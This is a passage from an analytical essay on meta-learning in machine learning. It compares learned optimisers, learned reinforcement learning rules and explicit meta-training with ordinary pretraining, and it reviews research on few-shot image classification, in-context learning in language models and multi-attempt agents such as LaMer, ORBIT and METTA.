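Even if one counts each core as a whole TPU, discovering Disco103 took about 4% as many chip-hours as meta-training VeLO. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, roughly the experience in three full experiments on each game, or 171 experiments in all. If the rule let later agents learn from half as much experience (an invented figure), it would take 342 new experiments to save as much experience as discovery used. Saving as much computation as discovery used would take more experiments, because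 calculating meta-gradients adds computation to each discovery step.

DiscoRL most clearly saves researchers' time, since designing a competitive algorithm by hand usually takes many people years of trial and error. People still designed the agent's architecture, the form of its outputs and the method of meta-training. Atari scores don't translate directly into a number of trials saved.

DiscoRL appears to cope better than VeLO with larger runs. Oh and colleagues report that the 2025 rule still works on agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used to discover it. But most of the evidence comes from games with a fixed list of actions, and it may not extend to robots, which have to choose exact forces and angles. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that reinforcement learning algorithms often transfer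 poorly to new environments. DeepMind has released Disco103 and the meta-training code, so others can test how well the rule transfers.

### Use in large training runs

No published frontier training run is known to have used a learned optimiser or a learned reinforcement learning rule. Laboratories keep many details of their training secret, so this is weak evidence about what they do internally. But Moudgil and colleagues describe adoption of learned optimisers as limited, and Huang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that hand-written optimisers remained dominant. A new optimiser can spread quickly if it works at scale. For example, the version of Muon compared with Celo2 came from the developers of Kimi, a Chinese large language model.

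Developers have good reason to be cautious about learned optimisers. If a learned optimiser would cut the cost of a run by 10%, but a failed run means starting again with Adam, it is worth using only if the chance of failure is below 10%. Developers can limit the waste by stopping a failing run early, but VeLO's worst failures came late in training or on models much larger than its training tasks, so small tests would have missed them.

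Researchers can avoid some of this risk by turning a learned rule into an ordinary formula. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* did this with a learned function that limits how far an agent's behaviour can change in one update. The researchers studied this function and found a simple equation that worked well in simulated control tasks. An engineer can inspect and adjust such an equation without running the learned network. Meta-learning then saves research time, and any saving in trials or computation depends on how good the equation is.

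## Whether ordinary pretraining saves as much

Most developers who want a system that learns from few examples pretrain a large network on broad data instead of using explicit meta-learning. They then fine-tune its weights on the new task or, with a language model, put some examples in the prompt. Pretraining is also expensive and has its own break-even number. But if a developer has to pay for pretraining anyway, and it saves as many trials on new tasks as meta-training does, an explicit outer loop is an unnecessary cost.

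### Recognising objects from a few pictures

In early image-recognition tests by Finn and colleagues, the meta-learning method MAML far outscored a fine-tuned network when given one labelled picture of each kind of object. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, found that such comparisons had badly underestimated fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues used an ordinary classifier as their baseline. They trained it on 64 kinds of object, with 600 pictures of each, then froze every layer except the last, which they replaced and trained on a few pictures of five unfamiliar kinds. With five pictures of each unfamiliar kind, this method scored 51.0% in earlier work and MAML scored 63.2%. When Chen and colleagues randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured the baseline's training pictures, a routine precaution against overfitting, its score rose to 62.5%. MAML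 scored 62.7% in their tests.

| Method | One picture of each kind | Five pictures of each kind | Five pictures of each bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, ordinary last layer | 42.1% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Frozen features, distance-based last layer | 48.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% | 51.3% |
| Prototypical networks | 44.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| Relation networks | 49.3% | 66.6% | 57.7% |

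The last two methods in the table meta-train a network to compare a new picture with the labelled ones. The right-hand column shows results with a larger network, where all the methods trained on general objects and then had to distinguish species of bird. Of the five methods, the plain baseline did best and MAML did worst. MAML improved considerably when Chen and colleagues gave it 100 gradient steps on the new task instead of a few. Its outer loop had prepared it for smaller adjustments than the bird task required.

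These methods did not use equal computation. Under the paper's settings, the baseline went through its 38,400 training pictures 400 times, or about 15 million pictures. Meta-training with five examples of each kind used 40,000 small tasks of 105 pictures, or about 4 million. MAML's inner loop passes some pictures through the network several times, so the gap in computation is smaller for MAML. Still, part of the baseline's success may come from longer training.

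In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020), Tian, Wang and colleagues got stronger results with almost the same method and a better network. On the standard test, frozen features scored 62.0% with one picture of each kind and 79.6% with five. The best meta-learning method with a similar network, MetaOptNet, scored 62.6% and 78.6%. On a larger dataset, the frozen features led by 3.8 and 2.9 points. Training a series of new copies of the network, each to match the previous copy's outputs as well as the correct labels, added about two points, but each copy requires another training run.

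The linear bounds help explain why frozen features do so well, since the saving on a new task depends on knowing the useful features, not on how they were found. Ordinary classification may also be a good way to find features, because the model has to distinguish 64 kinds of object at once, while each small task in meta-training involves only five.

MAML seems to work mainly by finding reusable features. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained networks with MAML and then let only the last layer adapt to each new task. Accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one picture of each kind, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They then removed the inner loop from the other layers during meta-training as well. This simpler method, ANIL, did about as well as MAML, and each training step was 1.7 times as fast.

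Joint training does not always give good features. Raghu and colleagues trained a network on many small tasks at once without adapting it to each, and its features were worse than random ones, probably because the same output stood for a dog in one task and an aeroplane in another.

Frozen features also have limits when the new task is less familiar. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a method that freezes the last layer in the inner loop and so forces the features to change. BOIL outperforms MAML and ANIL when the test pictures come from a different domain. In *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025), networks trained on crops in Latvia, or in Latvia and Portugal, were adapted to classify crops in Estonia from 20 examples of each type. Fine-tuning the whole network worked better than fine-tuning only the last layer in every case.

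### Which method wins on which tasks

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, objected that earlier comparisons had used different networks and training procedures for the two methods. They compared MAML with a pretrained network on 21 image benchmarks, using the same architecture and optimiser for both and training each until it stopped improving. They also measured each benchmark's diversity by how differently a fixed network responds to the tasks in it.

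Miranda and colleagues found that pretraining did slightly better on benchmarks with low diversity and MAML did slightly better on those with high diversity. The average differences were 0.09 and 0.11 standard deviations, respectively, counting only comparisons with a clear winner. In most of their experiments, one percentage point of accuracy equaled about 0.06 standard deviations, so these differences are less than two points.

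The two methods differ much more on individual datasets than they do on average. MAML led by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations on pictures of aircraft, while pretraining led by 1.0 to 1.3 on pictures of textures. Both datasets count as having low diversity, so something other than diversity must have determined which method won. On the more diverse benchmarks, MAML won 18 comparisons, pretraining won 6, and 18 had no clear winner.

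*The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021) had already found that the two approaches were equally accurate on the standard image test, which has little diversity. *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) objects that MAML is the simplest meta-learning method, so its results may not hold for others. Comparing methods only after they stop improving also hides differences in training time, because one may take much longer to reach that point. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that MAML needs more memory and is harder to use on large models.

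Developers can combine the two methods. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) describes a classifier trained first with ordinary pretraining and then with meta-learning. On a large dataset, the meta-learning stage raised accuracy from 83.5% to 86.4% when the classifier was given one example picture of each kind, but made no difference when it was given five.

The standard tests exaggerate how much either approach would save in practice, because the training and test images usually come from the same collection. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured this with three meta-learning methods on eight datasets, including photographs, handwriting, musical scores and medical images. Compared with learning only from the few labelled examples, prior training raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 percentage points when it used other classes from the same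 dataset, and by 23.8 points when it used a different dataset.

The choice of training data could matter even more than that gap. In a test with 20 handwritten characters and five examples of each, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on which other dataset the network had trained on. Training on the same dataset gave 61.7%. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also found that training without human labels worked almost as well as training with them, with a gain of 27.7 points compared with 28.0. This should favour broad pretraining, because unlabelled data are much easier to collect than thousands of well-defined tasks.

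### New levels, new robot tasks and new games

In reinforcement learning, researchers often meta-trained a simulated robot to run at certain speeds or with certain amounts of friction, then tested it at others. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) considered these settings variations of one task and thought the tests were too easy as a result. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, they tested learners on more distinct tasks, from unseen levels of one game to new games.

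Mandi and colleagues compared the meta-learning methods Reptile, RL² and PEARL with multi-task pretraining, in which one network learns all the training tasks together and then continues ordinary reinforcement learning on a new task. PEARL summarises recent experience in a short list of numbers and uses it to choose actions, without changing the network's weights. Not every method was compatible with every benchmark, so RL² appears only in the first column below and PEARL only in the other two.

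| | Coinrun, a platform game | RLBench, a simulated robot arm | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 100 to 10,000 levels | 10 | Up to 10 |
| Held-out tasks | 20 levels | 5, tested one at a time | 5 |
| Pretraining time | 10 GPU-hours | 96 GPU-hours | 24 GPU-hours |
| Time per adaptation run | 10 GPU-minutes | 36 GPU-hours | 1 GPU-hour |
| Best method | Multi-task pretraining | Multi-task pretraining and Reptile, about equal | None clearly better than starting from scratch |

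On Coinrun, every method trained for 100 million steps and then for 2 million steps on each new level. The multi-task network learned fastest and reached the highest score. Reptile also improved but stayed behind, and RL² did not improve. On the robot tasks, PEARL started at about the same level as the other pretrained networks but did not improve from there. It apparently benefited from training on varied tasks but had not learned how to adapt to a new one.

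Mandi and colleagues suggest that PEARL's training tasks were too easy to tell apart. A robot that can see whether it is facing a saucepan or a lamp doesn't need to infer the task from its recent experience, so training never teaches it to. When they fine-tuned PEARL on new Atari games, it did about as well as the other methods. As with MAML on birds, ordinary gradient descent made up for what the outer loop had not taught.

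The researchers also tried an easier test, in which the robot had to press buttons of unfamiliar colours. All the methods succeeded without any practice, so a test like this can make meta-learning look successful even if the network hasn't learned how to learn.

In the table, multi-task pretraining took as much time as 60 adaptation runs on Coinrun but fewer than three on the robot tasks. If it halved the time needed for each new task (an invented figure), it would break even after roughly 120 Coinrun levels or six robot tasks. On Atari it would never break even, since it brought no consistent saving.

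Mandi and colleagues describe multi-task pretraining as needing less computation than meta-learning, but they list times mostly for the multi-task networks, so it is unclear how much less. They also had few training tasks outside Coinrun. Larger networks trained on many more tasks, with several attempts at each, may do better than the versions of RL² and PEARL they tested.

### How predicting text can teach a model to learn

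Ordinary pretraining can produce fast learning in language models without anyone designing an outer loop for it. The models train by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of text, much of which contains small learning problems.

Suppose a web page lists the names and prices of 20 products, each followed by a stock code that combines the first two letters of the name with the price. A model that works out the rule from the first two lines can predict the other 18 codes, so it will have a lower loss on that page than a model that ignores earlier lines and has to guess each code. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that let the model learn from earlier text, although the loss measures only how well the model predicts the next word.

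Each page containing a glossary, table, completed form or list of translated phrases is a kind of learning run. In the inner loop, the model processes the page with fixed weights. In the outer loop, pretraining adjusts those weights over many pages. Prior-data fitted networks learn from synthetic datasets by the same process, except that a designer chooses their tasks.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, called this process meta-learning because it has two loops, and called the inner loop "in-context learning". GPT-3 does not qualify under the stricter definition of Hospedales and colleagues, because it was not trained with an explicit objective of learning quickly. But its outer loop does reward learning within a page, so the two definitions differ more about what the designer intended than about how the model works.

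The saving in trials could be very large. Brown and colleagues note that fine-tuning a language model for a new task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-3 usually received 10 to 100 in its prompt. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly, matching or exceeding the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. On many other tests, it trailed fine-tuned models.

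Most of that score did not depend on the examples, though. GPT-3 got 64.3% with only an instruction and 68.0% with one example. The examples may have clarified what kind of answer to give, while the facts came from pretraining. Brown and colleagues also found that larger models often gained more from examples than smaller ones, and suggested that the larger models might be better meta-learners.

In one of several accounts of what happens inside the model, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) explains in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning. The model's attention layers, which draw on earlier parts of the text, use the examples to compute something that has much the same effect as changing the weights, though the stored weights stay the same. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that this inner learning algorithm can have very different properties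 from the gradient descent that trained the model. Slow training can therefore produce a model that learns quickly from its input, which is what Cotra's argument for meta-learning requires.

### Learning a skill or recognising it

Cotra was not persuaded that GPT-3's abilities were the relevant kind of fast learning. A bilingual person who reads two English sentences with French translations, then a third English sentence, immediately understands that they should translate it, but they have not learned French from the examples. Likewise, a language model that can already translate between the two languages only has to identify the task from the prompt.

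Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns new tasks or only recognises familiar ones, and used "meta-learning" to cover both. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, because a model that can only recognise tasks saves trials on skills its training already covered but still has to be trained on everything else.

Tasks with random content can show whether a model is learning from the prompt, because it can't have remembered the answers from pretraining. In tests of this kind in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 had to infer a numerical relationship from examples. It matched or slightly outperformed a standard Bayesian method that starts from a generic prior. It also did better on later problems than on earlier ones in the same prompt, apparently because it adjusted its prior to the kind of problem it was getting.

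This is good evidence against the view that in-context learning is only recognition. It does not fully answer Cotra, who also cared about how long a skill takes to learn. A person can see a simple numerical pattern in less than a minute, but may need months to learn a new job. Cotra wanted to see a model acquire, over many rounds of interaction, a skill it definitely lacked.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) is a more demanding test. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that models could not have learned in pretraining, or almost certainly had not. Some describe the laws of a fictional country or an invented programming language, and others contain experimental data from which the model has to infer a rule. The model must apply this material in 1,899 tasks, about half of which depend on the solutions to earlier tasks.

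The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. One model was also tested without the new material and solved fewer than 1%. So when models solved a task, they had learned almost everything they needed from the prompt, but they usually failed to learn enough. They did worst at discovering rules from data and working with simulated environments, where they solved 11.8% of tasks on average. Many of the errors came from ignoring parts of the material. Some came from more general difficulties with long texts and detailed instructions, so the scores don't measure learning alone.

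Results on unfamiliar games have improved enormously since GPT-5.1, which is now an old model. Cotra said in 2022 that if a model trained on various video games could learn to play a new one decently within a few hours, that would be real evidence of efficient meta-learning. Results on ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench now come close to that standard for small games.

This weakens the claim that fast learning requires its own expensive training run. Cotra's video-game learner would have needed one, but developers now get this ability from models they train for other purposes. Those models are not necessarily cheaper. The training runs that Greenblatt expected in 2025 would use about 50 times as much computation as training Cotra's learner, but that computation also produces all of a model's other abilities.

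We can't credit these results to next-word prediction alone, because current models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning. The games also don't show that a model could learn a job over six months, which was Patel's complaint. They have simple rules, quick feedback and a history short enough to keep available to the model. The evidence supports in-context learning of new skills that take a person minutes or hours to learn, but it is much weaker for skills that take months.

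### Adding an outer loop to a language model

Even if pretraining already teaches a language model to learn, an explicit outer loop might still improve it. The obvious method is MAML, but applying it directly to language models requires second derivatives and a separate copy of the adapted weights for each task. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Snell and Griffiths, 2025) presents a less computationally demanding method called ABMLL.

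ABMLL builds on LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning large models. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two much thinner matrices. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a correction of rank 8 requires training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

In ABMLL, one set of corrections describes what the tasks have in common and another describes the current task. Each set includes an estimate of its uncertainty. Training rewards accurate answers but penalises task-specific corrections that move too far from the shared ones, so the shared corrections become a kind of learned prior. Memory use does not grow with the number of tasks.

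Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2. In the main test, they trained the models on 34 classification tasks, with 68,000 examples in total, and then for five gradient steps on each of 15 held-out tasks. The table also includes tests of inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and factual knowledge.

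| Method | Llama 3, classification | Qwen2, classification | Llama 3, inference | Qwen2, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, all tasks mixed | 71.6% | 66.3% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| LoRA, one task at a time | 74.5% | 69.6% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| Reptile | 73.0% | 72.9% | 83.3% | 79.0% |
| ABMLL | 75.2% | 74.1% | 82.2% | 77.2% |

On the classification tasks, ABMLL beat ordinary LoRA by 3.6 points for Llama 3 and 7.8 points for Qwen2. But training LoRA on one task at a time, without any shared prior, gave 2.9 of those 3.6 points for Llama 3. Meta-learning contributed more for Qwen2 and on the inference tasks. It made little difference on the knowledge questions, perhaps because practice at learning does not supply missing facts.

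ABMLL's peak memory use was 7.6% higher than LoRA's. Its extra computation is probably modest too, since most of the computation in both methods goes to running the large frozen model. Zhang and colleagues found further gains when they combined ABMLL with examples in the prompt. In this case, meta-learning supplements pretraining rather than replacing it.

Developers can also add an outer loop to pretraining. They might alternate next-word prediction with rounds in which the network adapts to a small task and the outer loop scores the adapted copy. In a test with the small language model GPT-2, Miranda and colleagues found no significant difference between MAML and ordinary pretraining.

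End-to-end test-time training instead aims to process long documents with much less computation. The model adjusts some of its weights as it reads, by predicting each next word and correcting its errors. It can then store what it has read in those weights instead of looking back over the whole text at every step. During training, the outer loop measures the loss after these adjustments and changes the starting weights to reduce it, as MAML does. However, each training step takes more computation because training has to differentiate through the adjustments.

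### Equal computation

A fair comparison would give both approaches the same total computation and then measure how many trials each needs on new tasks. The studies above mostly held something else equal, such as the network, the amount of experience or the point at which training stopped improving. Such comparisons tend to favour meta-learning methods that differentiate through an inner loop, because each of their training steps usually takes more computation.

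Suppose, for illustration, that an outer loop makes each step of pretraining take 1.5 times as much computation. With a fixed computing budget, the developer can then train on only two-thirds as much text, so meta-learning helps only if it improves the model more than the missing third would have. A short meta-learning stage after pretraining is much less risky. If it takes 1% of the total computation, the developer gives up only 1% of pretraining.

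On this evidence, explicit meta-learning probably adds little to broad pretraining at equal computation, raising accuracy by a few percentage points in favourable cases and often not at all. It helps most when the new task has very few examples and closely resembles the training tasks. The case for it is stronger where no good source of broad pretraining data exists. For example, TabPFN succeeded on tables by meta-training on millions of synthetic datasets, while learning to predict text had not worked as well for this kind of data.

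## Agents that learn a new task in a few attempts

An agent, a system that acts over many steps, usually learns much less from each trial than an image classifier, which receives the right answer for every picture. A robot cook may spend ten minutes on an omelette and then find out only that it failed, not which step went wrong. Reducing the number of trials needed would therefore help more here than in the image tests. Text also contains fewer examples of trial and error than of facts and finished work, so explicit meta-learning has a better chance of adding to what an agent learns from pretraining.

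### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates how little an agent learns from an attempt. In pretraining, a language model predicts every token and then sees the correct one. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. But a partly trained model can already guess a lot from the context, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits of new information per token for most of training.

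In reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, the model writes a long chain of reasoning and then learns whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information however long the chain is. Ord considered 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for the reasoning models of early 2025, and guessed a million for tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

| Training | Tokens per signal | Most information per token |
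|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, early reasoning models | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, longer tasks | 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

By these figures, a token of pretraining offers between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information as a token of reinforcement learning.

A pass-or-fail result provides a full bit of information on average only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a success provides about ten bits, but the average result provides only about 0.011 bits because nearly every attempt fails, as expected.

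Meta-learning can make this worse. If the outer loop scores only the last of the robot's 100 attempts in a kitchen, it gets at most one bit of information from the entire learning run. The problem of long horizons can therefore be measured in information as well as time.

Ord notes that both figures are upper limits, which a model may not reach. A program can sometimes give partial credit, which provides more than one bit. Information also varies in value, since users always care about success but hardly ever about the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning can still make a model very good at the tasks it practises, but that the shortage of information will limit its breadth.

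Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and strong gains can appear after ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is possible because the single bit of reward concerns exactly what the developer wants, while most of what a model learns from predicting tokens is unrelated to the task. As evidence, it points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which provides a signal on every token, works less well than rewarding success.

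The post is explicitly speculative, and it acknowledges that the shortage of bits is real. A few well-targeted bits can adjust a model that is already close to succeeding, but they can't teach a model a language from scratch. This would explain why older game-playing programs, which started from random weights, needed so much practice. It also means that the sample efficiency of later training comes partly from pretraining.

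Ord has since also argued that reinforcement learning needs roughly 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the data on this are thin. The estimate of bits per token doesn't settle the question either, because a constant disadvantage, however large, would make reinforcement learning need more computation without making its returns diminish any faster.

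### Cotra's test and the Atari programs

Cotra's 2022 test for efficient meta-learning was whether a model trained on various video games could learn to play a new one decently within a few hours. Predicting what happens on the screen would not be enough. Cotra also said that gradient descent would show the same efficiency without meta-learning if a model performed well on language tasks after training on no more words than a person encounters in a lifetime.

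Some hand-written algorithms already appear to have passed the games test. A standard benchmark allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the limit is a little under two hours of play per game. EfficientZero, published in 2021, was the first program to beat a human tester's score on the median game under this limit.

EfficientZero learns to predict how the game will respond to its actions, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves. Cotra objected that much of the program's play comes from the search, so the network has to learn only the game's dynamics. Cotra thought a person would need 15 to 60 seconds to learn those dynamics. By that estimate, the program is still 120 to 480 times slower than a person at learning them.

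BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 program, reached a level similar to EfficientZero's without search, so the objection about search doesn't apply to it. Its result suggests that two hours of experience can be enough to learn to play a game, not only to learn its rules. BBF uses a larger network than earlier programs of its type and updates it several times for every action. But unlike a person new to the game, both BBF and EfficientZero have to learn from scratch what objects are and that they move.

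Neither program meets Cotra's condition, because neither learns anything from one game that helps with the next. Each would have to start again from random weights and take another two hours to learn a 27th game. Both also save trials partly by using more computation on each one, so their compute efficiency improves less than their sample efficiency.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent comes much closer to what Cotra described. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The agent acts in a simulated 3D world, where a program generates tasks by varying the terrain, the objects, the goal, and the rules for what happens when objects touch. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent may have to try combinations of objects to find out which produces the object it needs.

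The method is a larger-scale variant of RL², in which the agent learns a new task through its memory while its weights stay fixed. Here the memory is a transformer, which can access earlier attempts. The agent gets several attempts at each task, and training favours tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current ability. On held-out tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players. Larger networks adapted better, and so did agents trained on a larger and more varied pool of tasks, as the theory of shared structure would predict.

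The handful of attempts came after billions of steps of meta-training. At 30 steps a second, one billion steps is more than a year of continuous play. The comparison with people therefore applies only to the inner loop. It shows that an outer loop can produce a learner that needs about as few attempts as a person, at least within one family of tasks. It doesn't show whether meta-training costs less than training separately on each task people care about.

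The Adaptive Agent comes close to passing Cotra's test. It learned to perform tasks it had never seen within minutes. But these tasks used the same simulated world, body and controls as its training tasks, so they were more familiar to the agent than a new video game would be.

### Rewarding one attempt for the success of the next

Later researchers started from language models, which spares the outer loop from having to teach everything. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains such a model on separate attempts, and an attempt that fails earns nothing, even if it reveals exactly how to succeed next time. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this with a method they call LaMer. The model makes up to three attempts at the same task, and each action gets credit for what happens in later attempts too:

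credit = reward in this attempt + γ × reward in the next + γ² × reward in the one after

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit an attempt gets for rewards in later attempts. It was 0.6 in the main experiments. If the model fails twice and then succeeds, for a reward of 1, its actions in the first attempt get a credit of 0.36 and those in the second get 0.6, ignoring a further discount within each attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the actions in both failed attempts zero credit.

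An invented example shows how γ changes what the model learns to do. Suppose the model can either guess, with a 30% chance of success on every attempt, or explore on the first attempt, which always fails but raises the chance of success to 90% on each later attempt. The run ends at the first success.

| | Guess | Explore first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, γ = 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Expected score, γ = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
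| Expected score, γ = 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Success within three attempts | 66% | 99% |

Training with γ at 0 or 0.3 would teach the model to guess, even though exploring is far better if the user can wait for a second attempt. A very high γ gives the model little reason to succeed early. Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6 worked best on two of their tasks and 0.9 on another.

Between attempts, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. It reads this reflection during the next attempt, and the reflection is rewarded during training if that attempt goes well. The reflections matter more than the record of what happened. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, the model succeeded within three attempts 56.4% of the time when it kept only its reflections, and 34.8% of the time when it kept only the record.

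The table compares LaMer with the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. Both started from the same 4-billion-parameter language model. Webshop is a simulated online shop in which the model has to find and buy a suitable product.

| Task | Method | Success in one attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
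| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse than ordinary training on the first attempt but much better on later ones, as one would expect from a model that has learned to give up some immediate reward for information. The model trained the ordinary way gains almost nothing from further attempts. Its training made its behaviour less varied, so after failing once it would tend to fail again in the same way.

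These figures also give a rough estimate of the saving in trials. If the model stops when it succeeds or after three attempts, a model with ordinary training needs 4.9 attempts per solved Sokoban puzzle, 3.5 per MineSweeper board and 2.0 per purchase. One trained with LaMer needs 3.7, 2.5 and 1.7, a saving of between 18% and 27%. This is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold savings in the theoretical examples. However, the comparison is with a model already trained on the same kind of task, not one that starts from nothing.

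LaMer took about twice as long to train as the ordinary method, even though Jiang and colleagues gave both the same number of attempts for each update. Ordinary training can run all its attempts at once, whereas LaMer has to finish one before starting the next. Much of the extra time is therefore spent waiting, and better scheduling might reduce it. LaMer's later attempts also include text from the earlier ones, which takes some additional computation to process.

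Evidence on unfamiliar tasks is more limited. In a simulated household described in text, the model trained on tasks such as cleaning or heating an object and putting it somewhere. On two kinds of task absent from training, LaMer succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But cooling an object and putting it away is similar to heating one, so a model could succeed largely by reusing what it had learned about the house.

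### Five training games and two new ones

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test by evaluating models on games they had not been trained on. They used their method, ORBIT, to train models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The test games were a maze in which the player sees only the adjacent squares, and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess.

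ORBIT is simpler than LaMer. The model gets three attempts, with the full record of them kept in its input, and the reward is the number of attempts that succeed. The model learned to reflect on its failures without being instructed to. In one maze, it summarised the two routes that had failed and then took a third.

| Success on the third attempt, 8-billion-parameter model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
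| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the five games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

On Mastermind, practising the five games in the ordinary way made the model slightly worse, while ORBIT more than doubled its success. This is good evidence that the model trained with ORBIT learned something general about using earlier attempts. The maze result is less clear-cut, because ordinary training provided over two-thirds of the improvement and most of the gain in exploration. After failing once, the original model visited 1.6 new squares in its next attempt, the ordinarily trained model 4.1, and the ORBIT model 4.7.

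Larger models gained more from ORBIT, almost entirely in the second and third attempts. The 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two test games. GPT-5.2 is now well behind the best models, but the result suggests that explicit meta-learning could still save computation by letting a small model replace a more expensive one on some tasks. The saving would recur with each use.

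ORBIT also bears on Ord's argument. A score of 0, 1, 2 or 3 carries at most two bits, and training consisted of 100 updates with a batch size of 64. Even if each batch contained 64 games with four learning runs apiece, the total would be 25,600 runs and at most 51,200 bits of reward, or 6.4 kilobytes. By Ord's estimate, pretraining could get as much information from about 17,000 tokens of text, the length of a long magazine article. A model would not learn to play Mastermind twice as well from one article, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model learns from them. The result fits the reply that a few bits can greatly improve a model that has already learned most of what it needs.

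By Cotra's standard, the main weakness is that the games are short. An attempt at the maze lasts at most nine moves and an attempt at Mastermind only three guesses, so both games are over in a few minutes. Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because longer records would not fit in the model's input. They also don't compare the cost of training with that of the ordinary method.

### A robot arm and a maze

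Long records are a similar problem for robots, which may take hundreds of small steps in each attempt. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the agent two kinds of memory. The first, used within an attempt, is a small network whose weights change at every step, as in test-time training for language models. The second is a set of short summaries, one stored at the end of each attempt, all of which the agent can consult in later attempts. The outer loop learns how the small network should update itself and how the agent should use what it remembers.

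This needs much less computation than a transformer that compares each step with every earlier one. In a run of 25 attempts with 500 steps each, such a transformer makes about 78 million comparisons. METTA compares each step only with the summaries, which takes 150,000 comparisons plus a fixed amount of work per step to update its memory. Training METTA took far fewer GPU-hours than training the transformer-based methods in the same tests, and about as many as training older methods such as RL².

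The main tests used a simulated robot arm. METTA succeeded on over 50% of attempts at kinds of task not included in meta-training, up to about 40 percentage points more than other methods. It had 25 attempts at each new task, although each learning run in training had only five.

However, another experiment suggests that the arm was not learning much during those attempts. When Najar and colleagues switched off the updates to the small network on one of the two main sets of tasks, the results hardly changed. The robot could see the goal in these tasks, so it only had to work out which kind of task it faced, which was easy. Cotra discounted this sort of recognition in GPT-3. The result also resembles the earlier one with PEARL, whose training tasks were also too easy to tell apart.

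The updates mattered a great deal when the robot had to discover something. In a task where the arm pushed an object to a hidden goal, the version without updates was still behind after 25 attempts. In a maze that gave no reward until the agent reached the goal, METTA took an average of 195 steps and visited 45% of the maze, while two transformer-based agents took 373 and 427 steps and visited 33% and 25%. These results came after 1.5 million training steps, or 300 full-length learning runs. That is very little training compared with the Adaptive Agent's, but it only taught METTA to learn mazes of a single size.

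### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

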